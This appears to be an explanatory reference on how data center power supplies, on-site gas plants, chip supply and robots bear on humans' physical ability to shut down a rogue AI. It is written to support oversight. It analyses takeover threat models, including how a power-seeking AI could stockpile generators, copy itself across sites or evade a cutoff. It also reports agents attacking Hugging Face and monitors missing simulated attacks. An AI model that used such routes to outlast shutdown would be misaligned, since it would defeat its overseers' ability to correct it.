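# How On-Site Power, Automated Chip Factories and Robots Could Weaken Human Physical Control over AI

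## What AI systems need from the physical world

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and the largest run on specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. People construct the buildings, run the power stations that supply them, make the chips and replace broken parts. So if an AI system seized power against its operators' wishes, people could in principle regain control by withholding the electricity, chips or repairs it needs.

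Three trends may weaken human physical control over AI. More data centers generate their own power, chip factories and their suppliers need fewer workers, and companies are developing general-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each one. How much these trends matter depends on the supply, because a data center stops within minutes or days without electricity but may run for years without new chips.

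### Inside a data center

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a building or group of nearby buildings that has a shared owner or operator and runs hardware specialized for AI. Most of that hardware consists of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) divides the chips' work into training, in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of data, and inference, in which the finished model responds to requests. An AI system that had taken over a data center would need inference to keep operating and training to build more capable successors.

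The chips are mounted in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and air cannot remove it fast enough. Pumps therefore push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

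AI hardware overheats very quickly if its coolant stops. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a 25-kilogram cartridge in orbit that draws 5 kilowatts. Without cooling, it warms by about 0.4 degrees a second (power divided by heat capacity) and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The same physics applies on the ground, though equipment there has different masses and margins.

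A data center also needs fiber-optic cables, which carry requests in and answers out and can link several sites for one training run. It needs diesel for its backup generators, natural gas if it generates its own power, and a stock of spare parts. New chips come from fabs, factories that make them on silicon wafers. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as the bottleneck because it makes so many of the AI chips (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). TSMC's fabs are a physical chokepoint, meaning a supply or site that AI systems depend on and that a limited number of people can cut off. A substation that feeds a single data center is also a chokepoint, but a much smaller one.

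Few people work at the data center itself. The developer of a 60-megawatt site in Texas expects 300 construction jobs and 24 permanent ones, according to BIC Magazine's *Giga Energy approves $1B lease on a 60MW Texas AI data center*. At that ratio, a 1,000-megawatt site would have about 400 permanent staff, though large sites may well need fewer per megawatt. Most of the people whose labour an AI system depends on work elsewhere, in mines, power stations and the factories that make chips and other parts.

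### The scale of one gigawatt

Engineers usually measure these sites by power. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or a thousand megawatts (MW), enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By Epoch AI's ratios, a 1 GW site at full load would deliver only about 410 MW to the GPUs. Another 215 MW would go to the other components in the servers and 90 MW to network and management equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses would take the remaining 285 MW.

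Such a site costs roughly $30 billion to build, most of it for computing hardware, and Epoch AI found that builders take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI also modelled a somewhat larger site, with 1 GW of computing equipment alone, and estimated that it would cost about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of buildings and hardware spread over their working lives. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation, a 14% overhead for cooling and losses) imply that electricity would account for only about $0.6 billion of that. Because electricity costs so much less than the chips it powers, an AI system with money, or people working for it, could afford to pay far above the market price for replacement electricity. Getting a generator or a working grid connection to the site would be harder.

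At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed two sites with more than 1 GW of computing equipment: Colossus 2 in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns, at 1,246 MW, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. The 99 sites on its list had a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. But Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major makers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Some of those chips may be in storage or out of service, but a good share of the rest must be at sites not on the list. Anyone trying to cut the power to every AI chip in the world would therefore start with an incomplete list of locations.

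### Partial seizure and correction

What AI systems need from the physical world matters because of an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The argument has six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand how power works; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that merely look safe enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

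Physical supplies matter mostly for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent human disempowerment. Carlsmith gave that step only a 40% probability, even granting all the earlier ones. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he saw a very large gap between harm on that scale and the disempowerment of everyone. An outcome between the two can be called a partial seizure, in which AI systems gain control of some resources, such as data centers, money or factories, without controlling the world. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice the behaviour and prevent the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. On this view, a partial seizure becomes permanent only if correction fails.

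His numbers are subjective, and he describes them as unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate of catastrophe from about 5% to more than 10%. His list of constraints is more useful here than the 40%. An AI system seeking power would want more computing hardware, and making chips takes time and factories that cost billions. It could control automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids much more easily than ones that need human labour. Where labour is unavoidable, it would have to pay, persuade, deceive or coerce people into working for it. Each of the three trends loosens one or more of these constraints.

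Carlsmith also gives two reasons people might end up living with a seizure. They may be unable to correct it, or they may be unwilling to accept the damage that correcting it would cause. His example of the second is an AI system with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. Many corrections would not require physical measures. A laboratory that can shut down a misbehaving system with an ordinary command doesn't need to cut its power, so physical supplies matter when ordinary commands have stopped working.

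### Fast supplies and slow supplies

Losing electricity affects a data center faster than losing any other supply, but cutting it off from the public grid does not by itself stop it. On 22 July 2026, a transmission line failed in Ashburn, Virginia, and data centers across the region switched to backup power, as their owners had intended, to protect their equipment. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, lost about 3,800 MW of demand without warning. An engineer who designs these backup systems wrote in Power Magazine that a facility keeps computing through such a transfer.

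A data center's backup power comes in stages. Some racks contain batteries that last for tens of seconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The site's main batteries carry the load for 5 to 10 minutes, or 15 at worst, until diesel generators start. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures cascade, reports that the industry's standard sets a minimum fuel reserve of 12 hours and that one large operator states reserves of up to 48 hours. After that, the site depends on fuel deliveries. People could therefore cut off the site's power within minutes if they can disable the batteries and generators too, and within a day or two if they can only cut the grid connection and stop the fuel trucks. If the site has its own gas plant, they would have to cut off the gas as well.

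Cutting the network cables also takes effect immediately. The chips keep computing, but the AI system can no longer use those cables to send instructions to a factory or copy itself to another site.

Cutting off spare parts, new chips or upstream labour would take months or years to have an effect. An AI system that receives no new chips can keep using the ones it has. Epoch AI's cost model considers working lives of 3 to 7 years for chips, though these are accounting lives and the hardware may last longer. The system would, however, quickly stop growing. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, after three years an AI system stuck with its present hardware would have an eighth of the power of a new leading site. This gap could matter a great deal if people still had trustworthy AI systems on their side and kept supplying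 them, but much less if the captured hardware were already enough to do serious harm.

### Three times to compare

The test applied in the sections that follow is this reference's own device and does not come from Carlsmith or Cotra. It compares three lengths of time. *Time to effect* is how long after a supply is cut the AI system stops or shrinks. *Replacement time* is how long the AI system, or people working for it, would need to find another source of that supply. *Holding time* is how long people can keep the supply cut, given the harm to themselves. Cutting a supply works only if

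time to effect < replacement time, and time to effect < holding time.

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the test behaves.

| Supply cut | Time to effect | Replacement time | Holding time | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power and diesel deliveries | 2 days | 60 days | 10 days | Yes |
| The same, with an idle gas plant on site | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 days | No |
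| All advanced chips | 4 years | 10 years | 1 year | No |
| AI chips only | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years | Yes |
| AI chips only, with robots able to build a fab | 4 years | 3 years | 6 years | No |

In the electricity case, the diesel runs out after 2 days, and the AI system's helpers would need 60 days to bring in generators. The same power lines serve a town whose residents can manage without them for 10 days. The data center therefore loses power on day 2, 8 days before people have to restore it. They must use those days to get into the building and remove or disable the hardware, or the AI system will start up again when the power returns. Passing the test is necessary for success but does not guarantee it. The idle gas plant would make the cut fail because it can take over long before the diesel runs out.

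Cutting off new chips has a different weak point. Suppose an AI system can run for 4 years on the chips it has and would need 10 years to set up its own fab. A ban on all advanced chips would probably fail, because hospitals, phone networks and carmakers need them too and, in this example, people give up after a year. A ban on AI chips alone does less harm, so people can keep it up for 6 years, which is long enough to outlast the system's supply. But if robots cut the time to build a fab to 3 years, this ban fails too, because the system can make new chips before its supply runs out.

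If an AI system can reach a second data center over the network, its replacement time for the first may be the few hours it takes to copy itself, and people would have to cut off both. A system can also prepare for a cutoff. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment because open power-seeking is not yet worth the risk. If it spent those years arranging for spare parts and generators, it would have lengthened its time to effect and shortened its replacement time before anyone considered cutting it off.

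### What AI could do and what it already runs

Replacement time depends on both the abilities of AI systems and the machinery they already control. Cotra draws this distinction in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, when she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. An AI system might be capable of running its whole supply chain if companies deployed it at every step, while people still built and maintained the power plants. Its replacement time would still be long, because if those people disappeared, the system might struggle to build robots fast enough to keep the grid running.

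Conversely, a factory that looks almost fully automated can still depend on people. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, such as repairing the robot or carrying parts to it. Such a factory stops some time after its last repair worker leaves.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long the gap between ability and deployment will last. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because its companies are already automating whatever they can. Lee points to Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when he visited six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profit margins are part of the reason. Chip production is much more profitable than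 delivery, which favours Cotra's side. But much of the supply chain is less profitable than a fab, and an AI system would also need mines and repair crews.

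## Who can switch off a data center, and how

Time to effect, replacement time and holding time all start when people cut a supply. Before that, someone has to notice that an AI system is misbehaving, find where it is running and have the authority to stop it. The company that runs the system can act first, followed by the operator of the building, the grid operator and a court or government. If all of them fail, people can still go into the building and disconnect the machines by hand.

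### The company's own controls

A company can stop its AI system by ending its jobs, the programs running on the chips. It needs no special legal power because it owns the software. The command takes effect almost at once, but deciding to give it takes longer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, describes OpenAI's new procedure for its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A monitoring system reads the reasoning that each agent writes out as it works and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no person involved.

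MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells similar controls to businesses that use agents. Customers can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

A 30-minute limit helps only after an alert arrives, and in 2026 OpenAI learned of two incidents long after they began. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. In August, OpenAI also learned that its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

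OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI overhauled its response system because of this attack, so the attack is not an independent test of the new system. Anthropic reported less encouraging results in its risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. When it tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, they never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. Axios reports that METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

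Laboratories have been willing to stop work once they know about a problem. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

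These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, which is evidence that a worried laboratory will stop. They are weaker evidence about a seizure of power, because the companies still controlled their machines and could take days or weeks to choose what to pause.

### The site operator

The company that uses an AI data center often does not run the building. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), a law firm's account of a Texas case, describes a planned 260 MW site that Crusoe is developing in partnership with Google. A third company, Ensign, has become the electricity customer. If Google lost control of its software, another company might control access to the electrical room.

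An operator can power down racks because it controls the electrical equipment. Its contract with the tenant may limit when it is allowed to do so, but the contract can't physically prevent it. The Texas case suggests that an operator willing to damage some servers could shut down a large site in half an hour. Crusoe told the state's Public Utility Commission that a shutdown within 30 minutes would cause hardware failures across its servers and could destroy data. The commission treated that as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in exchange for a faster connection, and still required the site to be able to cut its entire load in 30 minutes.

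Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, chips would run only with a valid licence. This would let one more party, the licence issuer, stop the chips by withholding a licence. The think tank believes that existing versions of this technology need to be made harder to circumvent. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more pessimistic about controls built into chips. They rate the readiness of these controls as low, a grade they reserve for measures that lack even working prototypes. Countries would also have to agree to put the controls in every advanced chip, and chips already in service would be unaffected.

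### The grid operator

Texas gives its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), explicit powers over large data centers. ERCOT handles about 90% of the state's electricity demand. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (SB6, 2025) sets rules for new or expanded sites that would draw more than 75 MW, a threshold the Public Utility Commission may lower.

When the grid is short of power, SB6 lets ERCOT have the local utility order some sites either to start their backup generators or to reduce their load. This applies to sites whose generators can carry at least half their demand, and only after ERCOT has used up nearly all the emergency help it can buy on the market. Sites that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025 must also install whatever equipment the utility needs to curtail them during "firm load shed", when a grid operator cuts off ordinary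 customers to prevent a wider collapse, though SB6 exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities. A separate, voluntary scheme pays sites of 75 MW or more to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

SB6 has two weaknesses as a way of stopping an AI system. Its emergency powers depend on the state of the grid, and the law does not let ERCOT disconnect a site because of what its software is doing. A site can also comply with an order to draw less power from the grid by starting its own generators, which keeps its chips running, as happened around Ashburn in July 2026.

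SB6 does not specify how quickly a data center must stop drawing power in an emergency. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has set a time limit for data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. Under its rule, *16 TAC §25.205*, such a site must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, without compensation. The Crusoe case, decided in July 2026, was the first test of the rule. A 265.5 MW wind farm already shared its connection with one data center of about the same size, and Crusoe wanted to add a second. The developers argued that ERCOT should not be able to cut 525.5 MW of computing to recover 265.5 MW of wind power. ERCOT replied that companies could otherwise pair a huge data center with a token generator, leaving ERCOT unable to cut most of the load.

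The commission agreed with ERCOT, reasoning that if only the first data center stopped, the second would absorb the wind farm's output and none would reach the public. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and the order provides for disconnecting the site at a physical breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. The conditions apply to the equipment as well as the owner, so they would remain in force after a sale, even if an AI system, or people working for it, bought the site through a new company.

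But the order also gives developers a reason to rely less on the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that such sites now essentially need enough backup power to run off-grid for a meaningful period, though he called this an untested assumption. White & Case likewise suggests that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage the use of long-lasting batteries and microgrids not connected to the public grid. The wider Crusoe site already has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction.

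Texas regulators have since added another ground for disconnection. They voted 5–0 to require data centers to stay online through brief disturbances, because a sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that sites that drop off could face an order to disconnect. This rule, too, concerns a site's electrical behaviour, so it would not apply to an AI system that misbehaved while drawing power smoothly.

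### Courts and governments

A government that wanted to close a data center because of the AI system inside it could ask a court for an order. US federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A judge could in principle issue one within hours, but it would take longer if there were disputed technical evidence about which system had done what, and somebody would still have to carry the order out.

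Regulators have more leverage before a site opens. Under SB6, ERCOT has 120 days to study a plan to connect a new data center behind an existing power plant, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or impose conditions. If the commission misses that deadline, the plan counts as approved. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a connection in Texas. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection process, due to start four days later, until the audit was complete. Abbott's letter held up a long queue of projects but did not affect sites that were already running.

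RAND, a US research organisation, has tested how officials might handle a much worse emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise, run four times with about 50 participants in all. Around a third were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president. At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were responsible, and that these agents were spreading around the world and taking control of factories.

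The players' first difficulty was not knowing whom to act against. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter Chinese action elsewhere. If a rogue AI system had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could not do both. They would have taken some steps regardless of the culprit, including isolating data centers that might be compromised.

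They also thought the government had a poor ability to shut down computer-controlled physical equipment. They wanted a list of the systems most at risk, working arrangements with the companies that make and run them, and a response plan written before a crisis. They thought the United States had done none of the preparation such a plan would need. Some suggested building shutdown switches into the equipment, and two of the groups discussed what that would mean for security and civil rights.

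This is evidence about opinion, not about how a real shutdown would go. The players had no preparation, and the scenario assumed that AI agents were already widespread. Its timing looks realistic, though. The fictional government took a week to learn that AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI took nine days to trace a much smaller attack to agents running on its own systems.

### Going into the building

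The owner can have its staff cut the power at any time by opening the breakers, and technicians already on site could do this within minutes. Police would normally need a warrant, a court order, or an emergency serious enough to justify entering without one. Once they can legally enter, most of the delay is travel time, unless armed robots or drones are guarding the site.

Sending people into a site can also be faster than waiting for it to run out of fuel. A crew that arrived in six hours could disconnect the generators and the racks long before a 48-hour diesel reserve ran out.

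Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose regular inspections and continuous government monitoring of AI data centers, possibly with inspectors on site. They see no technological obstacle to either measure. Inspectors would also shorten an emergency, because officials would already know what hardware was in the building and who could switch it off.

### How many sites people would have to reach

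Computing for advanced AI is fairly concentrated, but not in just one or two places. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, the largest sites on Epoch AI's list, have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment between them. Counting cooling and other overheads, as the list's total does, they account for perhaps 16% of the 20.4 GW at all 99 listed sites. The other 97 average a little under 200 MW each. The list is incomplete, so closing all 99 would still leave perhaps a third of the world's AI chips unaffected.

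Large campuses are easier to shut down than many small sites. They are hard to hide from satellites, and a single operator can shut down a gigawatt of load. If the same gigawatt were spread over twenty 50 MW sites, a shutdown could involve twenty operators and several utilities, and every site would fall below SB6's 75 MW threshold. A large campus may have its own gas plant, but people could still cut off the plant's fuel by closing the pipeline.

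Running copies of a model at many sites removes much of this advantage. As Vox points out, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, which requires a huge number of them working together. Closing the biggest campuses would therefore do more to stop an AI system from training a successor than to stop the system itself.

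Stopping the system itself would mean closing nearly every site before the system could copy itself elsewhere, so the slowest operator would determine whether the shutdown succeeded. As an invented example, suppose each site has a 95% chance of closing in time, independently of the others. The chance that all sites close in time is 90% with two sites but only 36% with twenty. Real failures would probably be linked, for example because several sites were in a country that refused to help.

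Barnett and colleagues therefore want governments to gather AI chips into a small number of secure, declared data centers. They expect this to take significant effort and argue that governments should start tracking chips across borders soon, because the task will get harder.

### If an AI system has already spread

The same paper lists emergency measures against a rogue AI system. Authorities would try to find the hardware it was using. They would slow its spread by having cloud providers, online banks and freelance work platforms verify customers' identities, and by urging the public not to cooperate with it. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need safeguards to keep one failure from causing others. Barnett and colleagues think shutting the system down would be relatively straightforward if it were confined to data centers, but they do not know whether anyone could do so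 if it had spread across personal computers.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI system that is spreading around the world, can survive without human maintenance and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore excludes cutting power to data centers, which is a local measure.

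His first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, since ordinary building materials weaken the pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI system, so their holding time would be very short.

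The second option is to shut down the internet. The United States does not control enough of the companies that carry long-distance traffic to do this through them. It has more influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are based in the country. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a capable AI system would need website names. Disconnecting the cables by hand would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would still have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

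Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that would either use up the computing power the rogue system needs or find and delete the system. He considers this more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control. But it could use whole data centers while the rogue system scavenged for computing power.

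He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His study is preliminary, and it considers only what one country could do alone, which rules out many of the better options. He thinks authorities who know which machines to target might do better to cut the power to a group of data centers or a whole region.

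## On-site gas power at data centers

Shutting off a region's public grid stops only the data centers that depend on it, and developers are now building many with their own gas-fired power plants. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because the plant sits on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Developers choose it mainly for speed. A new data center in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the data company Cleanview. Each megawatt of an AI data center can earn $10–12 million a year, so a developer may lose far more by waiting than by paying for an inefficient power plant.

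People have to cut two power supplies to a data center if its on-site gas plant supplements the grid connection, but only one if the plant replaces that connection.

### Ways to connect a plant

In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, describe four ways to power a data center. A *grid-supplied* data center runs on public electricity and keeps its own generators for emergencies. A *grid-parallel* one can run on public electricity, its own plant or both. An *export-only* one runs on its own plant and may send surplus power to the grid but may not draw any. An *off-grid* one has no working connection to the grid.

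The table shows these arrangements for a data center that needs 1,000 MW. The three grid-parallel examples come from Holbrook and colleagues, and the 1,200 MW plants in the last two rows are assumed for comparison. The count excludes emergency diesel generators, which people would also have to stop at any site that has them.

| Arrangement | On-site gas plant | Most it can draw from the grid | Power left without the grid | Power left without gas | Supplies to cut |
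|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | None | 1,000 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW | 1 |
| Grid-parallel, small plant | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 2 |
| Grid-parallel, full plant and full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 2 |
| Grid-parallel, full plant and small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 2 |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW | 0 | 1 |
| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW | 0 | 1 |

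People can shut down an off-grid site by cutting off its gas, even though no electric utility can disconnect it. A site with both a full grid connection and a gas plant big enough to power the whole site is harder to stop, because every chip would keep running if people cut off only one supply.

Developers value a second supply for much the same reason. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects with an expected uptime of 99% or 99.9% when they run alone, rising to 99.9% or 99.99% respectively once they connect to the grid. The grid connection therefore prevents about nine-tenths of accidental downtime, cutting it from about 88 hours a year to about 9 for a site that starts at 99%. It would protect the site against a deliberate gas cutoff in the same way.

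An off-grid site can still have more than one energy supply. Holbrook and colleagues say that one pipeline typically isn't enough for a large plant, which may also need a separate second pipeline, stored fuel or engines that can burn something else. To cut power to an off-grid site with two pipelines and a second fuel, people would have to cut off all three. A grid connection is a less independent backup if the region's power stations burn gas from the same pipeline as the site. Closing that pipeline could stop both supplies, but it would also cut off households, so people could not keep it closed for long.

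A data center at an export-only site is still wired to the grid through its power plant, and a limit on its connection keeps it from drawing grid power. Anyone cutting off the gas would be wise to open the grid breaker as well.

New rules in Texas may make it common for data centers to have a full on-site power plant and only a small grid connection. ERCOT will set a firm limit on how much power each new large site can draw from the grid, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). A site that wants more must either let ERCOT turn down its consumption or bring its own generation. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside this process, though they may still have to register with the state, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Off-grid sites therefore have fewer physical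 supplies, but fewer officials have authority over them.

### How much on-site power exists

Five research groups have published figures for on-site gas power, and the largest figure is more than eight times the smallest. The groups are Cleanview, SemiAnalysis, Global Energy Monitor, BloombergNEF and the energy-data company Enverus. Global Energy Monitor's count appears in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026), BloombergNEF's figure in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), and Enverus's forecast in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026).

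| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Martos, Global Energy Monitor | 189 GW | US gas plants in development mainly for data centers, on site or dedicated to them |
| Bloomberg, BloombergNEF | 114 GW | On-site gas power planned worldwide, at 115 projects |
| Thomas, Cleanview | About 90 GW | On-site generation planned at 59 US data centers |
| Holbrook and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | 75 GW | Binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers |
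| Haubert, Enverus | 22.5 GW | Demand from new US data centers that on-site plants will serve in 2026–2030 |

Much of the spread comes from what each group counts. Enverus forecasts the demand the plants will serve, which is less than their total capacity because they need spare machines. It expects 25.5 GW of new industrial demand, including the data centers, to require 31.6 GW of plants. Global Energy Monitor's figure is the highest partly because it includes plants that are dedicated to a data center but not behind its meter. More than half of the data-center projects it counts have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Thomas found that 60% of his 90 GW existed only as announcements or early plans.

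The SemiAnalysis figure is harder to reconcile with the Enverus forecast, since 75 GW of equipment could serve far more than 22.5 GW of demand. Some of the equipment may arrive after 2030, because the main turbine makers have sold out their earlier delivery slots. Some may never reach the intended site. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing second-hand market in turbines from failed projects, and say some buyers have ordered turbines without a data center to put them in.

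Estimates of the on-site capacity already running differ much less. BloombergNEF counted 2 GW worldwide in March 2026, and Thomas counted about 2 GW at four US sites in mid-2026. By the end of 2026, Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW, and Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing equipment. Three gigawatts is around 15% of the 20.4 GW capacity of the sites on Epoch AI's list. Some of the plants are at sites that also have a working grid connection.

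Thomas gives a range of 5 to 13 GW for the end of 2027. He assumes for the high figure that every project with a signed tenant finishes on time, and for the low one that many suffer delays like those that have already held up projects in New Mexico and New Jersey. The total "under construction" also depends on what is counted. Thomas lists only 1.1 GW of power plants in that category, but about 7.8 GW if he counts every site where builders have started on the data center. Global Energy Monitor's figure is 16.9 GW.

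### Four sites

Three-quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found running belongs to Colossus 1 and 2, the Memphis data centers built by xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company began bringing in gas generators on trailers in June 2024, and the first GPUs at Colossus 1 had power by early September. Colossus 1 later connected to the grid and kept its generators as backup, which gave it a second power supply.

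Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" equipment without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Tennessee officials would need Mississippi's help to shut down the plant, but they could still send people into the data center.

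*Stargate Abilene.* In January 2026, Crusoe finished the first ten gas turbines at this OpenAI campus in Texas. They supply 360 MW, and Crusoe plans about 1 GW of on-site gas power. The turbines let OpenAI begin large training runs before the full grid connection is ready, and can serve as backup afterwards. UA.News' Polish-language report *SpaceX prawdopodobnie otrzymał pierwsze zezwolenie na centrum danych w Teksasie* says that Oracle had completed six of the eight buildings by 10 September, and that Epoch AI estimates them at 618 MW. If the plant still supplies 360 MW, the campus would have at most 58% of its power without the grid.

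*Shackelford County.* OpenAI's other big Texas campus, Stargate Frontier, is an off-grid site with a planned 1.4 GW of computing equipment. VoltaGrid supplies the electricity. In November 2026 it received a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Its earlier permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs.

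Oracle is developing the Project Jupiter campus in southern New Mexico for OpenAI. *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzman, 2026) describes a 2025 amendment that exempts a private power network from state regulation unless it sells to a public utility. Jupiter still lacks the air permit and gas pipeline it needs.

The developers first applied in November 2025 to build two sets of gas turbines. They promised to keep each set's pollution just under 250 tons a year, the threshold for a longer federal review. The state's Environment Department found the proposed limits too close to that threshold to enforce. After about 7,155 public comments, the developers withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

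The pipeline's opening has slipped from August 2026 to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028. The state's Supreme Court also froze the permit proceedings on 23 August. It unanimously lifted the freeze on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

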